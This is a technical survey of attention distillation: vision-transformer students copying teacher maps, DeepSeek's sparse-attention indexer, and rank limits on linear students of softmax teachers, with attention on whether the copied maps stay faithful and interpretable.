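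They first compared the models' internal vectors using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same structure and 0 when they are unrelated. Both kinds of student were about as dissimilar to the fine-tuned teacher as a model trained from scratch. They used the fine-tuned teacher because features change a lot when a network learns to classify. But the fine-tuned and original teachers were very similar in their early layers, so the students' early features probably differed from the original teacher's too.

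Li and colleagues acknowledge that CKA can miss some kinds of similarity. If one model's features were a complicated but reversible function of the other's, the two would contain the same information but could still get a low score. The researchers therefore also compared predictions. The distilled student and the fine-tuned teacher each had 85.7% accuracy, and averaging their class probabilities raised it to 86.3%. Averaging can help only if the two models make different mistakes on some pictures. Even two separately trained networks of the same kind usually gain a little from averaging, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of features.

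The distilled student was also less accurate than the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to mislead classifiers, the student got 54.3% right and the fine-tuned model 56.5%. On a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the student got 56.8% right and the fine-tuned model 59.6%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to useful features that fine-tuning keeps and attention distillation discards.

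Ponnock's results weaken that argument. In smaller models, he found a similar gap in the ratio of accuracy on altered pictures to ordinary accuracy. In his three pairs of models, the distilled students trailed by 0.058, 0.032 and 0.018. But an automatic rule had stopped their training at different times, and the student that stopped earliest had the largest gap. When Ponnock let all three finish, the gaps shrank to 0.004, 0.001 and 0.011. At this scale, most of the gap came from unfinished training, though it's unclear whether the same is true of the larger models.

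The same runs support the main argument more strongly. In the run that Ponnock examined most closely, the similarity between rows within a head, one measure of the maps, had reached its final value by epoch 24 and stayed there. The automatic rule had stopped this student at 82.5% accuracy. By the end of the full run, accuracy had risen to 88.5% and the ratio on altered pictures from 0.437 to 0.490. Much of what the student was learning must therefore have been in the features, because its behaviour changed a great deal while its maps barely changed.

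Models with similar overall performance can also have very different maps. The fully trained students' ratios on altered pictures were between 0.485 and 0.490, close to the fine-tuned models' 0.491 to 0.496, and the students' ordinary accuracy was only about one point lower. Yet the fine-tuned models' maps were far from the teacher's.

Ponnock also changed the maps deliberately by adding a penalty that made the rows within a head less alike. The strongest penalty changed row similarity by about half the difference between distilled and fine-tuned models, but it had no detectable effect on the ratio for altered pictures among models of equal accuracy. With only three runs per setting, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points. It also changed only one property of the maps, so it doesn't rule out an effect of others.

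### Teachers with a different architecture

Copying a teacher's attention maps doesn't always help the student. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 families of vision transformers, always with a student of standard design. Seven families improved the student. With the other four (DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers, CLIP and BEiTv2), the student was up to 5.1 percentage points less accurate than one trained from scratch. Longer training didn't remove the problem.

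The four families have components that the standard student lacks. DINOv2, for example, uses learned factors to rescale the output of each block, and BEiTv2 also adds a term to its attention scores based on the distance between two patches. When Qin and colleagues added the missing components to the student, with random starting values, the teacher's attention became helpful for all four families. Without a teacher, students with these components did worse than standard ones, so the components weren't an advantage in themselves.

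With attention distillation, the standard student matched these teachers' maps almost perfectly in the early layers, but the KL divergence rose sharply in the last three. Adding the missing components kept it low in every layer. The student therefore failed at least partly because it didn't match the maps, so this isn't a clean case of equal maps with unequal results.

Their version of attention copy is also inconclusive. They describe it as copying and freezing the teacher's projection weights, which turn a token's vector into a query and a key. A student with different vectors would get different queries and keys from the same weights, and so different maps. The original method of Li and colleagues instead inserted the teacher's maps directly.

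The study shows that how good an attention map looks is a poor guide to how useful it is. Qin and colleagues scored how well the teachers' maps located objects. DINOv2 scored 69.8 but harmed its student, while DeiT scored only 51.6 and helped its own. Adding the missing components improved the BEiTv2 student's accuracy but lowered its map score from 68.2 to 51.6.

A student may need the teacher's architecture to make use of the teacher's maps, which is a concern for more efficient forms of attention. These students all used softmax, as their teachers did, and lacking a few components was still enough to cause problems. A linear student differs from its teacher much more, because it replaces the formula for the attention weights.

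### From maps to mechanisms

Distilled language models also often have fewer layers and heads than their teachers, so many of the teacher's maps have no counterpart in the student. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) examines this in DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student of the twelve-layer GPT-2. If a circuit in GPT-2 uses heads in the upper layers, the student can't simply keep them. It would have to perform the same computation in fewer steps or in another way, and comparing maps layer by layer could miss either solution.

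Training can instead target a known mechanism. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) does this for entity tracking, the task of following what happens to the things a text mentions. It pairs heads in a one-billion-parameter Llama student with the heads that form the entity-tracking circuit in an eight-billion-parameter teacher. To check the result, it compares the paired heads' internal representations and repeats a form of activation patching on the student.

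## What does a sparse model learn when its token selector is trained on full attention?

DeepSeek has applied attention distillation at a much larger scale, to turn a full-attention language model into a sparse one. The student is only the indexer, a small added network that picks which earlier tokens the main attention may use. It learns which tokens a layer's heads attend to on average, which is enough to choose a useful shortlist, but not which head attended to which token. After a short warm-up, no part of the training compares the model's attention maps with the original ones.

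### How DeepSeek trains the indexer

The model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) began as DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a full-attention model that could already read 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek Sparse Attention was the only change to its architecture. In each layer, the indexer gives every token s, up to and including the current token t, a score:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

The sum is over the indexer's own heads, which are few and need little computation. Each head has a query qⱼ and a weight wⱼ, both computed from the current token. All the heads share one key kₛ, computed from token s.

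For example, suppose the current token is "her" and the indexer has two heads, with weights of 1 and 0.5. The first head's products with "Maria", "lost" and "her" are 2, 0 and −1, and the second head's are −3, 2 and 1. ReLU sets the negative products to zero, so the weighted sums are 2, 1 and 0.5, and an indexer that keeps two tokens would keep "Maria" and "lost". The second head's strong mismatch with "Maria" has no effect on the score.

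In the warm-up, DeepSeek left full attention switched on and froze everything except the indexer. For each token, it added up the attention rows of all the heads in a layer and rescaled the total to sum to one. The indexer then learned to match this target p by minimising

KL(p ‖ softmax(I))

The warm-up took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek then switched on token selection, choosing 2,048 tokens per query, and trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps on 943.7 billion tokens, about 450 times as many as in the warm-up.

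### What the sum over heads discards

If one head gives all its weight to "Maria" and another gives all its weight to "lost", the target is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The target is the same if both heads split their weight evenly between those words. The indexer doesn't need to distinguish these cases, because all the heads in a layer use the same selection. They share it for speed, since each token has a single stored entry that all the heads read, according to *HISA* (2026), which proposes a faster search for the indexer.

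A sharp pattern can survive the sum even if only one head has it. Suppose one of the 128 heads in a DeepSeek-V3.2 layer puts all its weight on a single token in a 128,000-token text, and the other 127 give it none. The token still gets 1/128 of the target, 1,000 times its share if every head spread its attention evenly. At most 128 tokens can have a share that large, and the selector keeps 2,048, so a selector that ranked tokens exactly as the target does would always include this one.

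By the same reasoning, a perfect selector would pick every token that has more than 1/2,048 of the target. A token passes this threshold if any one head gives it more than a sixteenth of that head's attention weight, whatever the other heads do.

Diffuse patterns are not protected in this way. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 5,000 tokens adds only a fifth of the uniform share to each, so which of them are selected depends largely on the other heads. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the whole text puts only 1.6% of it on the 2,048 selected tokens. Softmax then rescales those weights to add up to one, making each 62.5 times as large. On a plot, the head would appear to focus on tokens that were selected because of other heads.

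Some useful mechanisms spread attention across many tokens. The head that tracks how deeply a Python list is nested, for instance, averages over all earlier tokens. Under top-k selection, it would average over a biased sample unless further training changed how it worked.

The guarantee for sharp patterns also assumes perfect selection, but the indexer only approximates its target. Training penalises it only slightly for missing a token that matters to one head. If the indexer gave the token in the 128-head example only the uniform share, that token's term in the KL divergence would be about 0.054.

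### Why the sparse maps can drift from the dense ones

During sparse training, the main model learns only from its language loss. The indexer still learns only from a KL divergence, which DeepSeek now computes over just the selected tokens, so the language loss can't correct the indexer.

A comparison restricted to the selected tokens can't detect a token that the indexer wrongly left out. Suppose the full-attention row for "her" has weights of 0.51 on "Maria", 0.31 on "lost" and 0.19 on "her". If the indexer scores these words −1, 0.5 and 0 and keeps two, it drops "Maria". The warm-up compares all three words, so these scores would produce a divergence of 0.44. In sparse training, DeepSeek rescales the full-attention weights on "lost" and "her" to 0.62 and 0.38. The indexer's scores for those two words give the same weights, so the divergence is zero.

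The indexer may still improve in such cases indirectly, because it uses the same parameters for every token and "Maria" may be among the selected tokens for another query. But it gets direct feedback about omitted tokens only during the warm-up, which uses about 0.2% of the training tokens.

The target also changes during sparse training. The main model adapts to the tokens the indexer selects, and the indexer learns from the adapted model's attention, so both can drift together from the original maps. The fine-tuned vision transformers in the previous section could change in a similar way, and their maps ended up far from the teacher's. DeepSeek used a low learning rate, which may have limited the change. *DeepSeek-V3.2* compares the sparse model's performance with its predecessor's, but does not compare their attention maps.

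Developers can avoid this drift by freezing the main model. In the first layer, each head's weights on the selected tokens are then the original weights multiplied by a common factor. Later layers receive slightly different vectors because earlier layers have dropped some tokens, so even a frozen model doesn't reproduce the original maps exactly.

### Indexer scores and attention weights

Someone inspecting such a model can read either the indexer's scores or the weights each head gives to the selected tokens. The scores look like a convenient summary because they cover every earlier token and DeepSeek-V3.2 has only 61 tables of them, one per layer, compared with 7,808 attention maps.

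But, as Dilbaz and colleagues point out, the indexer affects the main attention only by selecting which tokens the main attention can use. If the scores for "Maria", "lost" and "her" were 1, 2 and 0.5 instead of 2, 1 and 0.5, the indexer would keep the same two words and the layer's output would be identical. Likewise, the tokens ranked first and 2,048th are equally available to the heads, while the 2,049th is unavailable. A heatmap of the scores therefore shows differences among the selected tokens that don't affect the output.

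The heads' weights multiply the values, so they do enter the calculation. The layer takes nothing directly from a token outside the selection, though that token's information may still reach it indirectly. The weights on the selected tokens have the usual problems of softmax attention maps.

In some designs, a token's presence in the selection is only weak evidence of its relevance, because some tokens are always included. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat Sparse Attention*, describe a design from the Chinese company Meituan in which the first 16 tokens and the latest 1,024 always fill half the selection, and the indexer chooses the rest. They adopted this design after finding that the first and most recent tokens received about 83% of the attention in a full-attention model. They also give an example in which the indexer picked out both the key and the value of a fact hidden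 in a long text. This is a promising sign that people can read the indexer's selections, but it is one example from a task with an obvious right answer.

### How well do indexers find the dense model's top tokens?

Dai, Quan and Taha (2026), in *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers*, added indexers to three frozen full-attention models and trained them as in DeepSeek's warm-up. They took the tokens with the most attention, summed across heads, and measured recall as the share of these that the indexer also selects. The table gives recall for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model with 27 layers, when the indexer selects 2,048 tokens. The column for a random choice is calculated from the text length.

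| Text length in tokens | Random choice (%) | Indexer trained on 8K texts (%) | Indexer trained on 32K texts (%) | Indexer trained on 8K texts with skipped positions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 25 | 85 | 83 | 83 |
| 16K | 13 | 17 | 78 | 76 |
| 32K | 6 | 8 | 73 | 73 |
| 64K | 3 | 2 | 34 | 71 |

An indexer trained only on 8K texts did little better than chance at 16K. Perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, was 257% higher than with full attention.

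The main cause was the way the indexer represents distance. It rotates its queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, and longer texts produce combinations of angles that did not occur in training. When Dai and colleagues compressed the position numbers of a 32K text into the range used in training, recall rose from 8% to 60% without any retraining. Their own method leaves a random gap in the position numbers of short training texts, so the indexer learns about long distances with less compute.

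An indexer score therefore depends on distance as well as content, and a low score isn't always due to irrelevant content. DeepSeek trained its indexer on 128,000-token texts, so it should avoid this failure up to that length.

Even perfect selection loses some attention. In the same frozen model, the best 2,048 tokens held 96.6% of the attention at 8K, 91.4% at 16K and 88.9% at 32K. For Llama-3.1-8B at 128K, perfect selection failed unless the first two layers kept full attention. One possible explanation is that these layers spread their attention too widely for a small set of tokens to cover.

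Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LatentIndex*, measured how well the shared selection suits individual heads in DeepSeek-V3.2. For each head, they divided the attention that fell on the indexer's 2,048 tokens by the most that any 2,048 tokens could have captured. They report the average of this ratio over heads.

| Model | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
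| GLM-5 | 99.5% | 97.2% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

So one selection works fairly well for 128 heads on average, but less well as texts get longer. The measure is less reassuring than it looks for three reasons. First, it doesn't count the loss of diffuse patterns, so a head that spread its attention perfectly evenly would score 100% even if the selection removed 98.4% of its weight. Second, easy choices can earn a high score. If the first and most recent tokens receive as much attention here as in Meituan's model, a selector that kept only those tokens, regardless of the text, would score above 80%. Third, an average of 90% could hide a few heads that lose most of what they need.

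The figures also don't compare the model with its full-attention predecessor. Wang and colleagues calculated each head's full attention from the vectors that the sparse model produces as it runs. If sparse training changed what the heads attend to, the measure wouldn't show it.

Other studies define "recall" differently. In *AttentionIndex* (Park and Hwu, 2026), it is the share of the indexer's own choices that a faster, approximate search finds. With the block-by-block search from *HISA*, this fell from 83.9% at 16K to 41.8% at 256K on GLM-5.3. A low figure means that the fast search misses many of the indexer's choices, but it doesn't measure agreement with full attention. It still matters to anyone inspecting a deployed model, because if the service uses an approximate search, rerunning the full indexer afterwards could show tokens that the model never had access to.

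### Do different layers select the same tokens?

The indexer scores every earlier token in every layer, so developers would like several layers to share one selection. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that neighbouring layers choose mostly the same tokens, which would also give a person fewer selections to read. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (Levy, 2026) found much less agreement between layers after adding indexers to frozen Llama 3 models.

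| Study | Model | Text length in tokens | Tokens selected | Selection shared by adjacent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 30-billion-parameter model after sparse training | 200,000 | 2,048 | 70–100% |
| Zan and colleagues | LongCat-Flash-Lite with full attention | 8,192 | not given | 57% on average |
| Dai and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, frozen | about 32,000 | 2,048 | about 36–63% |
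| Levy | Llama 3 models, frozen | 500–1,500 | 64–256 | 36% on average |

The figures for DeepSeek-V2-Lite are converted from a different measure, which divides the number of shared tokens by the number selected by at least one of the two layers. The only model in the table that had undergone sparse training has the highest overlap. Such training might make layers select more of the same tokens, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

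Distant layers overlap less in the tokens they select. In the model Bai and colleagues used, early and late layers shared at most 40% of their selected tokens, so one layer's selection can't represent the whole model's.

One layer's top tokens can capture most of another layer's attention even when the two layers have many different top tokens. In LongCat-Flash-Lite, one layer's top tokens captured 93% of the next layer's attention, although the two layers had only 57% of their top tokens in common. But much of that 93% probably comes from the first and most recent tokens. If both layers include those, the earlier layer's selection captures only about 60% of the next layer's attention on the remaining tokens.

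The tokens on which two layers' selections differ can be important ones. Bai and colleagues tried to choose which layers could share a selection by measuring how much sharing changed each layer's attention output. This worked no better than spacing the remaining indexers evenly. They suggest that a borrowed selection can miss a few critical tokens, with effects that grow in later layers. Testing each change by its effect on the language loss worked better. With a quarter of the indexers, chosen this way, the model averaged 49.9 on long-text benchmarks, against 50.2 with all of them and 43.0 with an evenly spaced quarter.

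Developers can also train one indexer to serve several layers. Bai and colleagues prove that this has the same effect on the indexer's training as using the average of those layers' attention as the target. That average doesn't show which layer or head attended to a token. In a group of four layers with 128 heads each, one head would have to give a token more than a quarter of its attention to guarantee that the token is selected, compared with more than a sixteenth for a single layer.

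Selections also vary from one token to the next. In the Llama 3 models, more than half of the selected tokens changed, on average, each time the model generated a token. In *ADIndex*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how many different tokens 16 neighbouring queries selected between them on texts of about 128,000 tokens. The count would be 2,048 if the queries all selected the same tokens and 32,768 if their selections didn't overlap. The largest count in any group was 4,486 in one layer and 22,688 in another. So one row gives a fair idea of its neighbours in some layers, but in others a person would have to read each row separately.

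### Recall, benchmark scores and explanations

The sparse DeepSeek model performed about as well as its predecessor on standard benchmarks and in user ratings, and scored four points higher on one test of reasoning over long texts. Token selection therefore did little harm to performance, but these results don't measure whether the attention maps stayed the same.

Changes in recall don't reliably predict changes in performance either. Wang and colleagues tested both models without retraining them, sharing each selection across four layers. At a context length of 128K tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2's recall fell by 4.9 points, but its score on the RULER long-text benchmark fell by only 0.7. GLM-5's recall fell by 2.8 points, but its RULER score fell by 6.6. So the average share of attention that a selection keeps is a poor guide to whether it keeps the tokens a task needs.

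An average over ordinary text can hide similar losses. The indexer that Dai and colleagues trained with skipped positions raised the frozen DeepSeek-V2-Lite's perplexity by only about 1.2% at 32K. But when the model had to find four values belonging to one key, its success rate fell from 54.5% with full attention to 23.0% with the indexer. Perfect selection of 2,048 tokens reached 43.0%, so about a third of the loss came from the token limit and the rest from the indexer's choices. Sparse training might recover some of this loss, since the model's weights were frozen and could not adapt.

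None of these figures measures whether the scores or weights explain an answer. Recall measures agreement with full attention, which may not explain the answer faithfully either. An indexer with perfect recall would also copy full attention's bias towards the first token.

One experiment by Dai and colleagues does test whether the model uses the selected tokens. They hid a random passcode in a 32K text, asked the frozen model to repeat it, and removed the passcode from the selections in certain layers. Removing it from layers 7, 10, 12, 19 and 21 cut the share of passcode tokens the model got right from 100% to 34.7%, and the model reproduced none of the eight passcodes in full. Removing it from five other layers, or from layer 21 alone, had no effect, so a token's presence in a layer's selection doesn't show that the answer depends on it there. The selections came from the frozen model's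 own full attention, so the result may not hold for tokens that an indexer chooses or for a model after sparse training.

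## How much of a softmax teacher's map can a linear student copy?

Unlike a model with top-k selection, a linear student has no softmax, so it may be unable to produce some of its teacher's maps. It can often still reproduce the teacher's outputs.

### Two training targets

A developer can train each linear layer to match the teacher's layer in one of two ways. Output matching compares the vectors that the two layers produce, usually by squared error. Map matching compares their rows of weights, as attention distillation did in the vision transformers:

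output loss = Σₜ ‖teacher's output at t − student's output at t‖²

map loss = Σₜ KL(teacher's row t ‖ student's row t)

Suppose a head attends to two tokens that both have a value of 10. The teacher gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both heads output 10, so the output loss is zero and training on it would not correct the student's row, even though the map loss is 1.76. If the second value were 10.1, the outputs would be 10.01 and 10.09, and the squared error would be only 0.0064. Two mentions of one name can have nearly equal values, so matching outputs may not determine which mention the student attends to.

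In longer texts, the values don't have to coincide. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that the longer the text, the more ways a softmax row can change without affecting the output. With 1,000 tokens and 64 entries per value vector, as in BERT, a row can change in at least 935 independent directions. They proposed removing the part of each row that has no effect, and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, effective attention matched the raw weights on texts of up to 64 tokens, but correlated with them less as texts grew longer. It also lacked the raw weights' peak on separator tokens in the middle layers.

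Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that a head can't produce every alternative map, because all the map's rows come from the same short queries and keys. Softmax maps are therefore less arbitrary than the earlier proof suggests. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also proved that alternative maps do exist for long texts when the softmax is removed. Attention without the softmax is the simplest form of linear attention, with raw query and key vectors as features and no denominator.

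Both proofs concern a single text, but a student has to match its teacher on many texts with one set of parameters, which leaves it less freedom. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that softmax heads with different query–key parameters can't produce the same outputs on all inputs, even if every input has only three tokens. This result covers only softmax heads, so it doesn't guarantee the same for a linear student.

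### The rank limit

Map matching would fix the student's map if the student could produce the teacher's. Magnitude neglect limits how sharp a single row can be, and linear attention also limits all the rows together.

Each feature defines a pattern over the text, which lists how strongly each token's key has that feature. In "Maria lost her", the keys had features (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), so the two patterns are (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1). Every row of the map mixes these two patterns in proportions that its query sets. With 64 features, every row mixes the same 64 patterns, however long the text is.

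The rank of a table is the largest number of its rows that are independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Without a causal mask, a linear attention map with 64 features has a rank of at most 64. *Breaking the Low-Rank Dilemma of Linear Attention* (2024) points out that the denominator doesn't raise this limit, because it only divides each row by a single number.

A softmax teacher's scores have the same limit on rank, since they are also products of queries and keys, but the exponential removes it. For example, a score table with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) has rank 1. Taking the exponential of each entry gives a table with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2.72), which has rank 2.

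Suppose the teacher's input has 1,000 tokens and each token attends only to itself. The teacher's map then has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so it consists of 1,000 independent patterns of equal strength. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best rank-64 copy keeps 64 of these patterns and loses the other 936. Its squared error is therefore 936, compared with 1,000 for a map of all zeros.

One student that reaches 936 divides the tokens into 64 groups of 15 or 16, with one feature per group. Each token spreads its weight evenly over its group, so only 6–7% goes to the right token. No student with 64 features, non-negative weights and rows that sum to one can average more than 6.4% on the right token, because the diagonal of such a table can't add up to more than its rank. The KL divergence from the teacher therefore averages at least 2.75 per row.

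The limit applies to the size of the weights, not their order. With only two features, each of 1,000 tokens can still give its largest weight to itself if the keys point in different directions within a quarter circle and each query points the same way as its own token's key. But if the directions are evenly spaced, each token's weight on itself is only about one part in a million larger than its weight on its neighbour, which is less than the rounding error of the 16-bit numbers that models commonly use.

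A high rank does not always make a map hard to copy, either. If each token gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token and 0.1 to itself, the rank is still 1,000, but the best copy with 64 features has a squared error of only about 9.4, compared with 820 for a blank map. However, that remaining 1% contains nearly everything that distinguishes one row from another.

The limit shows up in trained models. *FLatten Transformer* (Han, Pan and colleagues, 2023) examined one layer of the image classifier DeiT-T, with 196 patches and 64 features per head. The softmax map had rank 196, and the linear map had rank 54.

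Zhang and colleagues stress that the limit doesn't rise as the text grows. With 10,000 self-attending tokens, the lowest possible error would be 9,936. A developer can raise the limit by using more features, which takes more memory and computation. But the extra capacity may go unused, since *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) reports that in trained linear models, a few directions hold most of the running total's content.

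### Exact outputs from a distant map

The rank limit does not necessarily prevent a linear student from matching the teacher's outputs. In the example with 1,000 tokens that each attend only to themselves, the teacher's output for each token is that token's own value vector. If these vectors have 64 entries, all 1,000 outputs lie in a 64-dimensional space.

Effective attention gives a map that produces exactly the same outputs as the teacher's. Its rank can't exceed the number of entries in a value vector, so a linear head with 64 features, no mask and no denominator could reproduce it. The output loss would then be zero, and anyone who checked only the outputs would conclude that the student had copied its teacher perfectly, even though the squared distance between the two maps would be 936.

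The features needed for this depend on the text, so a student with fixed parameters generally can't match the outputs exactly on every text. But the example still shows that a small output loss doesn't guarantee that the student's map is close to the teacher's.

### Causal masks and decay

Language models use a causal mask, which sets the weights on later tokens to zero. The mask alone can remove the limit on the whole map's rank. If a head has a single feature that equals 1 for every token, its unmasked map is all ones and has rank 1. With the mask, the rows for three tokens are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Their rank is 3, because each row includes a token that the rows above it don't.

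*Transformers are SSMs* (2024) generalises this mask by replacing each 1 with the product of the decay factors between the two tokens. If every factor is zero, the head clears its running total before adding each new token, so every token attends only to itself. One feature is then enough to reproduce the 1,000-token example exactly, and the lowest possible error falls from 936 to 0.

Links between distant parts of a text remain difficult to copy. *Transformers are SSMs* proves that every rectangular block on or below the map's diagonal has rank at most the size of the state, which here is the number of features. All information that the second half of a text receives from the first half has to pass through the running total at the midpoint. Decay can shrink that total but can't add features to it.

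For example, suppose a text consists of 500 tokens followed by the same 500 again, and each token in the second half attends to its counterpart in the first. This attention forms a 500-by-500 block with the same pattern as the self-attending map. A student with 64 features has a squared error of at least 436 out of 500 on this block. If its weights are non-negative and each row sums to one, it can put at most 12.8% of its weight on the right token, on average. Softmax heads that continue repeated text have patterns of this kind, so the limit affects behaviour that people often want to trace.

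The bound also holds when the decay is a matrix instead of a single number, as in Gated DeltaNet. A layer can exceed it by splitting the links among its heads. Eight heads with 64 features each have 512 patterns in total, enough for the 500 links. But then no single student head would have a map like the teacher's, so a head-by-head comparison would show poor fidelity even if the combined map were right.

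Han, Pan and colleagues restored their linear map to full rank by adding a convolution over neighbouring patches. The convolution adds no links between distant patches, so the block of the map that connects the top of a picture to the bottom still has rank at most 64. A full-rank map is therefore weak evidence that a student can copy long-range attention, whether the extra rank comes from a convolution, a mask or decay.

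### Linear layers distilled from softmax layers

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) used output matching to distill the softmax layers of small transformers into linear layers. The transformers had learned to predict sequences of number vectors, not text. Each sequence had its own hidden matrix, which turned each vector into the next with some noise, so the model had to work out the rule from the vectors it had already seen.

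The researchers recorded one softmax layer's outputs on new sequences and trained a linear layer to reproduce them from the same inputs. They then replaced the softmax layer with the linear one and measured the transformer's prediction error. They tested each layer separately, so the results don't show how errors would build up if all the layers were linear.

From the second layer onward, the replacements worked almost as well as the originals, provided the vectors had enough entries (the tests ranged from 4 to 60). The first layer couldn't be replaced in this way. Its softmax maps put nearly all their weight on the current and previous vectors, which let it copy the previous vector into the current token. A likely reason for the failure is that these linear layers had no decay, and so no simple way to ignore everything older. The limit on distant blocks doesn't explain it, because the first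 layer's pattern links only neighbours.

Von Oswald and colleagues also describe the weights of a distilled layer as "surprisingly similar" to those of the softmax original. They appear to mean the layers' learned parameters, not their attention weights, and they compared them by eye in a two-layer model with one head. A softmax layer and a linear layer with the same query and key parameters compute the same scores from the same inputs but produce different maps. Softmax turns scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 into weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, while these linear layers use the scores themselves as weights.

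Softmax is almost linear when its scores are close together. With scores of 0.1, 0.05 and 0, the attention weights are 0.350, 0.333 and 0.317, which is an equal share for each token plus a small adjustment roughly proportional to its score. If the tokens' values are −10, 0 and 10, the contributions from the equal shares cancel out and the output is −0.33. A linear head with weights of 0.017, 0 and −0.017 gives almost the same output, though its map has no equal shares and includes a negative weight. This may be why the later layers were easy to replace. If so, a good match in outputs would be little evidence that the maps match.

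The task also suits linear attention unusually well. The model can estimate the hidden matrix by gradient descent, which adjusts a guess in the direction that reduces the error. Starting from a guess of zero, one step gives this prediction:

prediction = η · Σᵢ (xᵢ · x_now) xᵢ₊₁

Here x_now is the current vector, the sum runs over earlier pairs of neighbouring vectors, and η is the step size. This is linear attention, with x_now as the query, xᵢ as a key and the vector that followed it as the value. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one linear layer can carry out this step if each token already contains the previous vector, which the first softmax layer copies in. When they trained a single linear layer on such tokens, it learned almost exactly this calculation.

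Every earlier pair contributes to the estimate, so the model doesn't need to single one out. Another strategy is to use softmax to find the most similar earlier vector and predict whatever followed it. In a comparison of the two, this strategy became less accurate as the vectors got longer, while fitting a linear rule to all the pairs remained accurate. Training therefore favoured a solution that linear attention can express.

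Language models often have to retrieve a specific item, such as a name or a passcode, from much earlier in the text. A linear student's small state hurts it more there than in a task where it can combine all the evidence into one estimate. The 2023 result is therefore probably too optimistic for language model distillation. This experiment is also only part of the evidence on what linear students can copy, since Hedgehog and LoLCATs train linear attention to imitate softmax attention too.
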